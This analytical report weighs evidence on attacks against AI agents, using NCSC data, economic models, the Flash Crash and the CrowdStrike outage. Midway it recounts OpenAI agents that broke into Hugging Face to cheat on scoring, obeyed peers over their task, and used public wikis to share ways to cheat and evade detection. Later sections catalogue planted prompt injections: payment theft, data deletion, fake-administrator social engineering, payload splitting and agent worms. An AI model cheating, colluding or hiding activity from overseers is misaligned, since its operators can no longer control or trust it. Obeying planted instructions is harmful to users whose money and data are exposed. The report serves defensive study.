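Criminals now have AI that could help them build more complex attacks, but so far they have mostly used it to carry out familiar attacks faster. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November 2026, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software originally designed for authorised security testing, which runs AI agents that search for weaknesses and exploit them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that these tools were quicker and more thorough than human attackers, and cheap to run. But none of the weaknesses were new, and the NCSC said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.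 It thought ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without saying which services to look at or how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a common type of database flaw.

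AI models also use simple methods when they act as the attacker. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

All this is evidence about attackers' habits. The victims were mostly ordinary computer systems, so the NCSC's finding is weak evidence of how well attacks on AI agents would work. It does support the sceptics' prediction that attackers who get a powerful new tool will first use it on old weaknesses.

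The same episode is a warning against relying on the absence of reports. On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was uncovering far more software flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC announced an increase that had begun in September. The two statements aren't about quite the same thing, but a real change seems to have taken many weeks to become public. A month or two without reports is therefore weak evidence that nobody is attacking agents in a new way.

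### The attacker's choice in numbers

The sceptical argument fits in one line:

expected gain = chance of success × payoff − cost

Herley stresses that the gain has to be an average over all attempts, including failures, and that the cost has to include finding victims and cashing in. An attacker who wants money will choose the option with the highest expected gain, or do nothing if every option loses money.

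A small criminal group might be choosing between two projects for the next six months. The figures here are invented, but the structure of the choice is realistic. A simple campaign with stolen passwords and plain injections costs $20,000 and has an 80% chance of bringing in $100,000, so its expected gain is 0.8 × $100,000 − $20,000 = $60,000. An injection worm costs $200,000 to build and has a 2% chance of making $5 million, so its expected loss is $200,000 − 0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000. The assumed $5 million payoff is already generous, at nearly twice what the big spam network earned.

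The table shows how far each term would have to move, with the others unchanged, for the worm to become the better choice.

| Term | Starting value | The worm is the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Worm's chance of success | 2% | above 5.2% |
| Worm's payoff | $5 million | above $13 million |
| Worm's cost | $200,000 | below $40,000 |
| Simple campaign's chance of success | 80% | never |

The chance of success has to rise 2.6-fold, while the cost has to fall fivefold. So in this example a somewhat more reliable worm would matter more than a much cheaper one. An analyst who is unsure whether the chance is 2% or 6% can't say which option the group should prefer, and nobody has measured this chance for a real worm.

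Even if the simple campaign stopped working altogether, as in the last row, the group would turn to some other crime rather than build the worm, because the worm itself loses money.

Expected gain also makes the worm look more attractive than it is, because a small group may not survive a long run of failures. Even if the group could afford ten independent attempts, it would spend $2 million and still have an 82% chance of failing every time.

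### Replies to the sceptics

The best-supported reply is that AI makes complex attacks cheaper, so work that once needed a skilled team may soon need only a modest budget. The NCSC found that AI-assisted attacks were cheap, and capabilities are still rising quickly. On 1 December 2026 it told organisations to reassess their risk, in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute has built.

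But AI makes simple attacks cheaper too. If it cuts both costs in the example by 80%, the simple campaign nets $76,000 and the worm $60,000, so the group still prefers the simple campaign. The worm becomes more profitable only once both costs have fallen by about 89%. A fall that large is plausible, given how fast the cost of skilled work with AI is falling. AI can also raise the worm's chance of success, since automated search already finds injections that human testers miss. But the reply lacks evidence that attackers put their savings into more complex attacks. The NCSC's findings so far suggest that they make more attempts instead.

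A second reply, that better defences against simple attacks will push attackers towards complex ones, holds only if the complex attack is profitable and is the next best option. Suppose AI has cut the worm's cost to $70,000, leaving an expected gain of $30,000, while the simple campaign still costs $20,000. If defenders then cut the simple campaign's chance of success from 80% to below 50%, the group switches to the worm. Neither change alone would have been enough. But an attacker whose injections stop working may well go back to stealing passwords. And because a worm is made of injections, a model that resists plain injections better will often resist the worm better too.

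The displacement argument is much stronger for compositional attacks. The more widely companies use filters that check each document separately, the more an attacker gains by splitting an instruction across several documents. This reasoning is sound, but none of the evidence here shows attackers doing this. The closest evidence is an NCSC warning, reported by Martin, that today's AI hacking tools are noisy and easy to detect but future ones may prioritize stealth.

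Some attackers don't want money. Herley explicitly excludes them from his analysis, and several of the obstacles he describes don't apply to them. Saboteurs don't have to cash in, and they may want the attack to be noticed. If a government valued the disruption from the worm at $50 million, a 2% chance of success would be worth $1 million to it, five times the worm's cost. Some criminals could also avoid the usual difficulty of cashing in. For example, someone planning to set off a cascade among trading agents could first bet on prices falling, though the trades would leave a trail for investigators.

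There is good evidence that such attackers exist, but less that they would target AI agents. A government that wants to disrupt a country will compare the worm with other options, such as an ordinary attack on a power company. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of the AI hacking tools that the NCSC described. So at least some state-sponsored groups, whatever their aims, are using the same tools as criminals to exploit the same old weaknesses.

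The final reply is that rare attacks can still matter most. It is compatible with the sceptics' estimate of likelihood, and it rests on arithmetic rather than on evidence about attackers. Victims can lose far more than an attacker earns. A worm that deletes files, for example, might earn its creator nothing and cost everyone else billions. Suppose a country suffers 1,000 simple attacks a year that cost $20,000 each, or $20 million in total. A 1% annual chance of a systemic attack that costs $5 billion adds an expected loss of $50 million a year, which makes the systemic attack the bigger problem. At a 0.1% chance, the expected loss is $5 million, and the simple attacks are the bigger problem.

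## The case that correlated accidents will come before attacks

The sceptics' arguments are about what attackers choose to do, so they don't apply to accidents. Some researchers worry more about accidents than attacks. They think agents that behave alike can cause a large failure with no attacker involved, and that attacks will come later, because attackers will learn from each accident where a system is fragile.

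*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the first half of this argument in detail. It argues that agents are similar because few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but acknowledges that newer developers such as DeepSeek have done so more cheaply, which could spread agents across more models.

Agents can also make each other's mistakes worse through feedback loops, as in an interdependence cascade. Fast agents can go around a loop many times before a person notices. Testing agents one at a time doesn't reveal this problem. Errors can also build up without a loop. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. It answered about 96% of factual questions correctly at first, but under 60% by the eighth rewrite, although nobody had tampered with the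 text.

Two of the many contributors, Matija Franklin and Joel Leibo, also wrote the DeepMind paper on agent traps, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent support.

Accidents and attacks both require similar or tightly coupled agents, but an accident also requires an unlucky event, while an attack requires somebody able and willing to cause one. Suppose accidents happen at an average rate of *a* per year and successful attacks at *b* per year, independently and at constant rates. The chance that an accident comes first is then *a*/(*a* + *b*). If there is an average of one accident every two years and one successful attack every ten, this is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. At the same rates, there is still about an 18% chance of a successful attack within two years.

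The view also fits some attacks much better than others. False rumours, sudden price moves and faulty updates are common, and any of them could set off congestion or a cascade. But a text that tells an agent to copy it, or a harmful instruction split into matching pieces, rarely arises by chance. For self-replicating injections and compositional attacks, *a* is therefore close to zero, and there is little reason to expect an accident first.

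### The Flash Crash

The usual example of a feedback loop among automated agents is the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and recovered most of it soon afterwards. The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US securities and futures markets, published a joint account that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*.

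A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, bought some of the contracts and were soon trading them among themselves. In about 15 seconds, these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the regulators' report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Because the selling program tied its sales to volume, this trading would have made it sell faster.

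By then, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic five-second pause in trading stopped the E-mini's fall, and prices began to recover. But some individual shares and funds kept falling, and over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier.

People still disagree about the cause. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that some high-frequency firms' programs had pulled out of the market, which led to further falls. Kirilenko and colleagues studied every account that traded the E-mini and found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three previous days. Both could be true if the withdrawals happened mainly in other markets. Short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. If Kirilenko and colleagues are right,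 the fast traders didn't have to do anything unusual for the market to crash, and testing their programs beforehand might have revealed nothing wrong.

The official account drew partly on an early version of this study, so the study is not an independent check on it. All four authors had also worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors. Nanex, a market data company, disputed the official account and argued that the large seller never sent orders designed to trade immediately. But Menkveld and Yueshen (2016), whom Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half the seller's orders were of that type.

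The Flash Crash may also have involved an attacker. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade. They alleged that his spoofing contributed to the crash, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. How much difference the fake orders made is disputed. But in the five years before the charges, anyone counting cases would have listed the crash as a pure accident.

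### A faulty update

Machines that share a component can also fail together without reacting to one another. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration update to Windows computers that ran its software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online ten days after the update.

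AI agents could fail in much the same way, since a company that updates a model can change every agent running on it. Hammond and colleagues recommend gradual releases for this reason. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of the machines first and noticed the crashes before going further, about 80,000 devices would have failed instead of eight million.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant each agent to work alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for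 sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many were stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board had never been solved by any of its models.

METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved in the incident were copies of a single research model. The 90% rate overstates how often copies of a model will act together, because these agents had already found the board and stayed on it. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in total, the 700 attackers were only 3.5% of them, but that rate is too low because many of the rest used other models or never came across the board.

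The figures also don't show whether copies of a model joined because they reasoned alike or because other agents asked them to. Both seem to have mattered. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task but joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare groups of identical agents with mixed groups, and compare results with and without communication between agents.

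A simpler accident had happened a few days earlier, on 4 July, when sustained heavy activity by agents knocked out a software service that OpenAI ran internally. An attacker would set a congestion trap to cause this kind of damage, but here nobody had set one.

The other incident began in May on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits there, sharing ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. The messages carried 3,700 different agent names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), though one agent could have used several. Five days after the first Reuters report, Satter and Seetharaman reported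 in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that investigators put the number of further sites between just over ten and 23. The reporters described this behaviour as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam.

OpenAI believes that many separate agents picked up the habit of unauthorised communication from training in which agents learned to work in teams. It found that severe cases became more common during one training run. If training was the cause, the failure resembles CrowdStrike's, since a change made in one place reached every copy. The problem may not be unique to OpenAI. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their own AI systems had also gone rogue.

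METR's investigation had serious limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact the report, although METR says that no important information was lost this way. They also had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that OpenAI's terms ruled out a genuinely independent investigation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The approximate counts are probably sound because they come from a large archive of messages, but the explanations of why agents joined are less certain.

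It is also unclear how far the incidents reflect the behaviour of agents in ordinary use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards. But researchers think the agents on the wiki were answering difficult research questions, which makes their behaviour harder to attribute to hacking tests.

### From accident to attack

An accident proves that a system can fail all at once. For an attack to happen, someone must also be able to cause that failure, usually at a chosen time, and gain something from it.

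The CrowdStrike outage would have been very hard for an outsider to cause. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) argues that attackers could not have used the flaw to run their own code or gain extra privileges on a computer. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, though it says the analysis was peer reviewed. A saboteur might have wanted only to crash the machines, but the faulty file arrived through CrowdStrike's own update system, and anyone who controlled that system could do plenty of damage without the flaw. So attackers learned from the outage how many machines one update could reach, which helps them choose a target, but they didn't learn how to send one.

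Outsiders could at least take part in the Flash Crash, since anyone with enough money can sell futures, but setting off a crash on demand is harder. The mutual fund's sale was exceptionally large and came on a day when fears about Europe had already pushed the Dow Jones share index down 2.5%. Sarao spoofed the market on many other days without crashing it. Profiting from a crash would also be difficult, because prices recovered within minutes and exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades.

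The wiki incident comes closest to something an attacker could have used. Anyone could edit the wiki pages that the agents were reading, whereas the board in the Hugging Face incident was inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI found that agents in the Hugging Face incident did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. An outsider posing as an agent might therefore have been able to steer some of the agents on the wiki. There are no reports of anyone trying, and few people could have known about the opportunity. Researchers found the messages in late August, after the activity on the wiki had stopped.

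This timing is a problem for the idea that attackers learn from accidents. By the time outsiders read about an accident, the owner has often had weeks to fix its immediate cause. OpenAI had already quarantined the research model and begun isolating its test systems more strictly before it published its full account. But attackers can still use more general lessons, such as that a market may run out of buyers or that agents tend to trust one another, and they may not need the original flaw to produce a similar failure. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Raman and colleagues (2019) showing that coordinated false information about energy use could destabilise a power grid and even cause blackouts, which also happen by accident.

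The public may not hear about accidents in time for them to serve as a warning. In the wiki incident, the agents started writing on the wiki in May, and the public found out in September. OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks before Reuters reported it, according to people familiar with the matter, and the company confirmed it only after the report. Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose it, although the EU's AI Act does require companies to report serious incidents to regulators.

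## What has been seen outside the laboratory

Several companies and one academic team have searched the web for instructions aimed at AI agents. They found thousands, so ordinary indirect prompt injections have reached step 4 of the ladder (attempts in the wild). But their surveys contain very little evidence of success, and no clear example of a systemic attack or of an instruction split across separate sources. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a confirmed case of either.

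### Instructions planted on the web

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the largest count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). More than half of the matches were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection. Removing these left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

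That is about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to 285 hosts. A site owner can easily repeat one instruction on every page, so the number of injections is much larger than the number of people involved. Two other databases, which list machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections.

About 81% of the injections in Common Crawl came from the site's own operator. Only 220, or 1.8%, were in comments and other text from users, although posting such text requires the least access to a site. Many injections were defensive. Across all three databases, about 4,000 were meant to stop AI systems from using a site's content and about 3,000 were meant to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation.

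In April 2026 Google published a similar scan of several editions of Common Crawl, each with 2–3 billion pages. It searched for well-known phrases, had its Gemini model sort the matches by intent, and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, helpful notes for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A few were crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Google saw no significant use of the data-stealing prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

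Google also found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple them in a year. But Google does not report the number of cases, so the rise is hard to interpret. An increase from 25 to 33 could easily be chance, while chance would be hard to accept as the explanation for an increase from 2,500 to 3,300. Even then, one operator could have caused the increase by adding the same instruction to 800 pages.

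*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 22 techniques for building and hiding injections. The most common aim was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Social engineering, such as posing as an administrator, made up 85.2% of the methods used to overcome a model's safeguards. One page advertising military glasses contained 24 separate attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve the advert.

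Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for four familiar phrases. Some are plainly hostile, including one that tells an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Others look like jokes or protests, such as one that asks for a poem about corn and another labelled "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label is meant to mislead anyone who inspects the page, but it could be accurate.

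Sewani also argues that shared wording on several sites suggests organised tooling, but site owners copying a joke from one another would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. The surveys overlap, since the site with the PayPal instruction also appears in Unit 42's list.

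### From attempt to success

Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using these injections. However, it grades an injection's severity by what the attacker intended, because defenders can rarely see which techniques work. A hidden comment telling an agent to delete its database therefore counts as critical even if no agent ever obeyed it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed successful attack on an ad-checking agent in actual use.

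Khodayari and colleagues tested the injections they had found by having 13 models summarise web pages that contained them, in 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received the page as plain text had the highest compliance rate, 8%. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model distinguish a hidden comment from an article.

Injections can still succeed at such low rates. Suppose a million agents each read 100 random pages a day. If one page in 124,000 contains an injection, the agents would come across about 800 such pages a day, and at a compliance rate of 1% they would obey about eight. Real agents don't choose pages at random, so the true figure could be far from eight. But ordinary injections have probably reached step 5 many times without anyone documenting it, if a spoiled summary counts as the attacker's goal. None of these surveys identifies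 a victim of successful theft, however.

Attempts to make money have continued since the surveys. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) describes research by the security company Proofpoint showing that criminals have also begun to advertise injection tools on closed forums. Prices start at about $150 a month, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

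Sellers of injection tools presumably expect criminals to find injections profitable, but their advertisements don't prove that the tools work. An earlier underground market for AI models built for crime declined once buyers found the models technically weak, according to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). If the injection tools do work, their low price supports the sceptics' argument that criminals have little reason to build a worm.

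### The nearest cases to compositional and systemic attacks

Payload splitting, in which an attacker breaks a command into pieces, made up 1.8% of the methods Unit 42 saw for overcoming safeguards. It is a compositional attack only in a narrow sense, because the attacker puts all the pieces on one web page, in different elements of its code.

A defender can counter splitting within one page by checking the text of the whole page. That doesn't work if half the instruction is in an email and the other half on a website, because a web scanner never sees the email. Splitting across sources is also harder for the attacker, because the agent has to read both halves and connect them. Unit 42's finding therefore puts splitting within one page at step 4 but is hardly evidence about splitting across sources. Attackers have also divided harmful work into innocent-looking requests, as in the 2025 espionage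 campaign run with Claude, but there the AI was the attackers' own tool.

The nearest thing to a systemic attack is malware that spreads through programmers' AI tools. When coding agents open a project, they automatically load certain configuration files and treat the contents as trustworthy. Check Point Research describes a worm that installed itself permanently in Claude Code and other coding tools as it spread between machines. Another worm, GlassWorm, hid in extensions for programmers' software, copied itself into packages that connect agents to outside tools, and reached more than 150 code repositories.

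These worms infected real machines, so they rank high on the ladder as ordinary malware. It is less clear that they were systemic attacks on AI agents. Unlike Miessler's imagined worm, GlassWorm could apparently spread without any model following an instruction. But malware that hides in a file many agents load automatically does exploit behavior those agents share.

A forecaster who counts such malware could put systemic attacks at step 4, since attackers have tried them but Check Point Research describes no large-scale failure of agents. One who requires the agents' own responses to cause the damage would leave them at step 3. These forecasters disagree about what a systemic attack is, and they would need to agree on a definition before comparing their probabilities.

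### What scanners and investigators miss

Common Crawl skips websites that require a login, so it contains very little social media. It also contains no private email, workplace chat or company documents. Miessler expects a worm to spread in these places, and OpenAI's test injections copied themselves there. A worm could move through thousands of inboxes without appearing on any web page that Google or Khodayari and colleagues could find.

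There are signs of prompt injection in at least one place besides the open web. DavidTKeane's *moltbook-agent-social-ai-prompt-injection-dataset* lists about 3,080 suspected injections from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. This is weak evidence because it is one person's upload and doesn't show whether any agent obeyed.

A second gap is that Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all began by searching for known phrases, and Google acknowledges that it might have missed uncommon ones. A careful attacker would avoid known phrases, so the finding that attacks are unsophisticated is partly a result of how people searched. A scanner that looks for the right phrases can also miss them if it reads the page too early. Unit 42 found a page with a script that assembled its instruction only after a delay, when an initial scan would probably have finished.

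How much these gaps matter depends on the attack:

- A mass attack that repeats one instruction on thousands of public pages should be fairly easy to find. Khodayari and colleagues found one template on 1,018 hosts.
- A congestion trap or a cascade may need only a false price or a fabricated report. There is no instruction to an AI, so a search for typical phrases can't find it.
- A compositional attack across sources is nearly invisible to these scans, because each part looks harmless and the other parts may be somewhere private.

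The lack of recorded compositional attacks is very weak evidence that nobody has tried one, but stronger evidence that there has been no crude mass attack through the open web. How much a forecaster can infer from zero recorded cases depends on how likely it is that someone would have noticed and reported a real one.

Attacks are difficult to notice, even for their victims. Check Point Research studied intrusions in which attackers used AI to do much of the hacking. In most of them, the attackers' own mistakes or monitoring by the AI provider revealed the AI's role, rather than anything the victim detected. These were attacks by AI on ordinary systems, but attacks on agents are likely to be at least as hard to notice. A user whose agent leaks a file may see only a normal summary. A company that does discover the cause may prefer not to publish it.

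### Detection figures and headlines

Security companies can see some of what web scans miss because they inspect the prompts that their customers' AI systems process. Check Point Research found that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed in May, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Long prompts often include web pages, documents or the output of other tools, so the company took the rise as a sign that indirect injection is becoming more common.

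This is plausible, but other explanations are possible. Customers may have been testing their own defences more often. Agents were also reading more outside text, as Check Point Research notes, which gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. When real attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If one long prompt in 1,000 is malicious, a detector that catches all of these but also flags 0.8% of harmless ones will flag about 0.9% of long prompts, and nearly nine in ten of those flagged will be harmless.

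Check Point describes the finding with varying caution across its publications. In its summary of 14 July 2026, Check Point Research concludes that indirect injection "is becoming more operationally relevant". On its blog, Check Point calls it an operational threat. The headline in Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* is "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months", which presents an inference from the length of prompts as a measurement.

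The full report also cites the study of 1.2 billion addresses and Forcepoint's ten cases as support. Only the detection figures are new, so an analyst who has already counted the study and the ten cases would be counting them twice by including them again.

Check Point, Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against these attacks, so they have a reason to make the threat sound serious. Google's incentives are mixed, since it sells security products but also wants people to trust its agents. These incentives don't make the observations false, but they do make the data more useful than the companies' descriptions of it, especially since Google and Forcepoint found similar material in the same month and described it very differently.

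### Counts of papers and red-team finds

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 284 distinct attacks on agents from 98 sources. Of these, 18, or 6.34%, were multi-agent attacks. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their figures reflect the literature and not how often attacks happen, so 6.34% is not an estimate of the share of real attacks that are multi-agent. The catalogue mixes attacks seen in the wild with experiments and theoretical descriptions, and several entries can come from one paper.

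A catalogue lists each technique once, however often people use it. Unit 42 describes a dozen methods for overcoming a model's safeguards, but social engineering accounted for 85.2% of its detections and payload splitting for 1.8%. Each would make up about 8% of a list of the dozen methods, which would understate social engineering about tenfold and overstate payload splitting more than fourfold.

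Even the number of entries depends partly on judgement. Two reviewers, working separately, identified 280 and 251 attacks in the sources that Truong-Le and colleagues collected. Of the 367 different attacks they listed, only 164 appeared on both lists. The 6.34% is also not a combined figure for systemic and compositional attacks. The multi-agent class includes only attacks in which interaction between agents is central, so it leaves out a mass attack on agents that never communicate. Attacks split into harmless-looking parts have no class of their own and are scattered among several.

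Large counts of working attacks from red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, are misleading for a similar reason. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same small model. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282, according to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026).

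He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. The strongest attack succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) against the copy trained on PISmith's collection and on 11 (27.5%) against the other. If PISmith had found more kinds of weakness, its copy should have been the safer one. The test was small, and He and colleagues had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked. But Zorz notes that the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups the researchers tried.

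He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse it with new wording. Both tools reward variety, but mostly measure it as differences in the text, so RL-Hammer could earn the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. The problem may be widespread, since *AutoPI* (2026) points out that most automated injection attackers are designed for a high success rate and don't make variety of technique an explicit goal.

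A red team's 7,000 working injections may therefore be a few techniques repeated with small changes, much as 54 templates account for nearly all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. The total is good evidence that the tested agent was vulnerable, but it can't be used to estimate the number of attacks per year, because the red team decided how many times to try.

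## How strongly AI agents fail together

People who expect a systemic attack soon and people who doubt it disagree first about how similar AI agents are. If an injection that fools one agent usually fools the rest, an attacker needs to find only one that works. If agents differ, the attacker must repeat much of the work for each product, which strengthens the sceptics' argument about cost.

Agents can fail together because many products run on the same model, because different models have similar training, or because otherwise unrelated agents read the same poisoned page. Each cause needs its own evidence, since a company that switches models to avoid sharing one with other products may still have agents that read the same poisoned page as everyone else's.

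### What correlation does to the odds

Suppose an attacker sends one injection to 1,000 agents, and each has a 2% chance of falling for it. On average, 20 will fall for it, however alike the agents are. If they fail independently, the number that fail follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of about 4. The chance that more than 100 fail is then below one in 10³⁶.

The beta-binomial model adds correlation by splitting the attack into two stages. Chance first decides how well this particular injection works, which gives a success rate *P* between 0 and 1. Each agent then falls for it independently with probability *P*. In symbols, with *X* as the number of agents that fall:

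*P* ~ Beta(α, β), and given *P*, *X* ~ Binomial(1000, *P*)

The beta distribution is a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on α and β. The average success rate is α/(α + β), which has to be 0.02. The correlation between any two agents is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). Setting ρ to 0.3 gives α ≈ 0.047 and β ≈ 2.29.

At a correlation of 0.3, if one agent fails, the chance that another fails rises from 2% to about 31% (0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98). The chance that more than 100 agents fail is then 5.8%. The table shows other correlations, with the average number of failures kept at 20.

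| Correlation | No agent falls | More than 100 fall | More than 500 fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | practically never | practically never | practically never |
| 0.1 | 42% | 6% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 5% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 98% | 2% | 2% |

The chance of losing more than 100 agents hardly changes as the correlation rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so a forecaster who cares about that threshold needs only a rough estimate of the correlation. The chance of losing more than 500 rises about a hundredfold over the same range.

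Strong correlation also makes most attacks fail completely. At a correlation of 0.3, three unrelated injections in a row would compromise no agents about 41% of the time. A few failed attacks are therefore weak evidence that a population of agents is safe.

The model treats every pair of agents as equally correlated. Real agents come in groups that share an underlying AI model, so how strongly they fail together depends partly on the size of those groups.

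### Many products, few models

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 prominent agents and finds that almost all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Only nine explicitly let users choose between providers. Twenty support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so agents built on different models can still share a faulty connector.

The index counts products, so one with a hundred million users counts the same as one with a thousand. Surveys of companies come a little closer to measuring actual use. Of 162 enterprises that named their main agent platform in August, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Coding looks more concentrated, with two companies holding 70% of a $34 billion market (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion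 this year*).

Based on Marshall's figures, the chance that two randomly chosen enterprises share a main platform is 0.33² + 0.24² + 0.11², or about 18%, plus a little for the smaller platforms. The same calculation for coding, weighted by spending, gives at least 25%. These figures only approximate the chance of sharing a model, since one platform can run several models and versions. But if they are roughly right, most pairs of companies use different suppliers, so the similarity between different models matters more for the whole population than the similarity between copies of the same model.

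### Shared wrong answers

Most research on how strongly AI systems fail together looks at ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used an audit of commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of texts. The audit ran from 2020 to 2022 and covered eleven datasets, with three competing systems for each task. On one speech dataset, the three systems failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their failures were independent.

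Competition between suppliers did little to reduce shared failures. Only about 10% of a system's gains came on items that both its rivals got wrong, although these items made up 27% of the possible gains.

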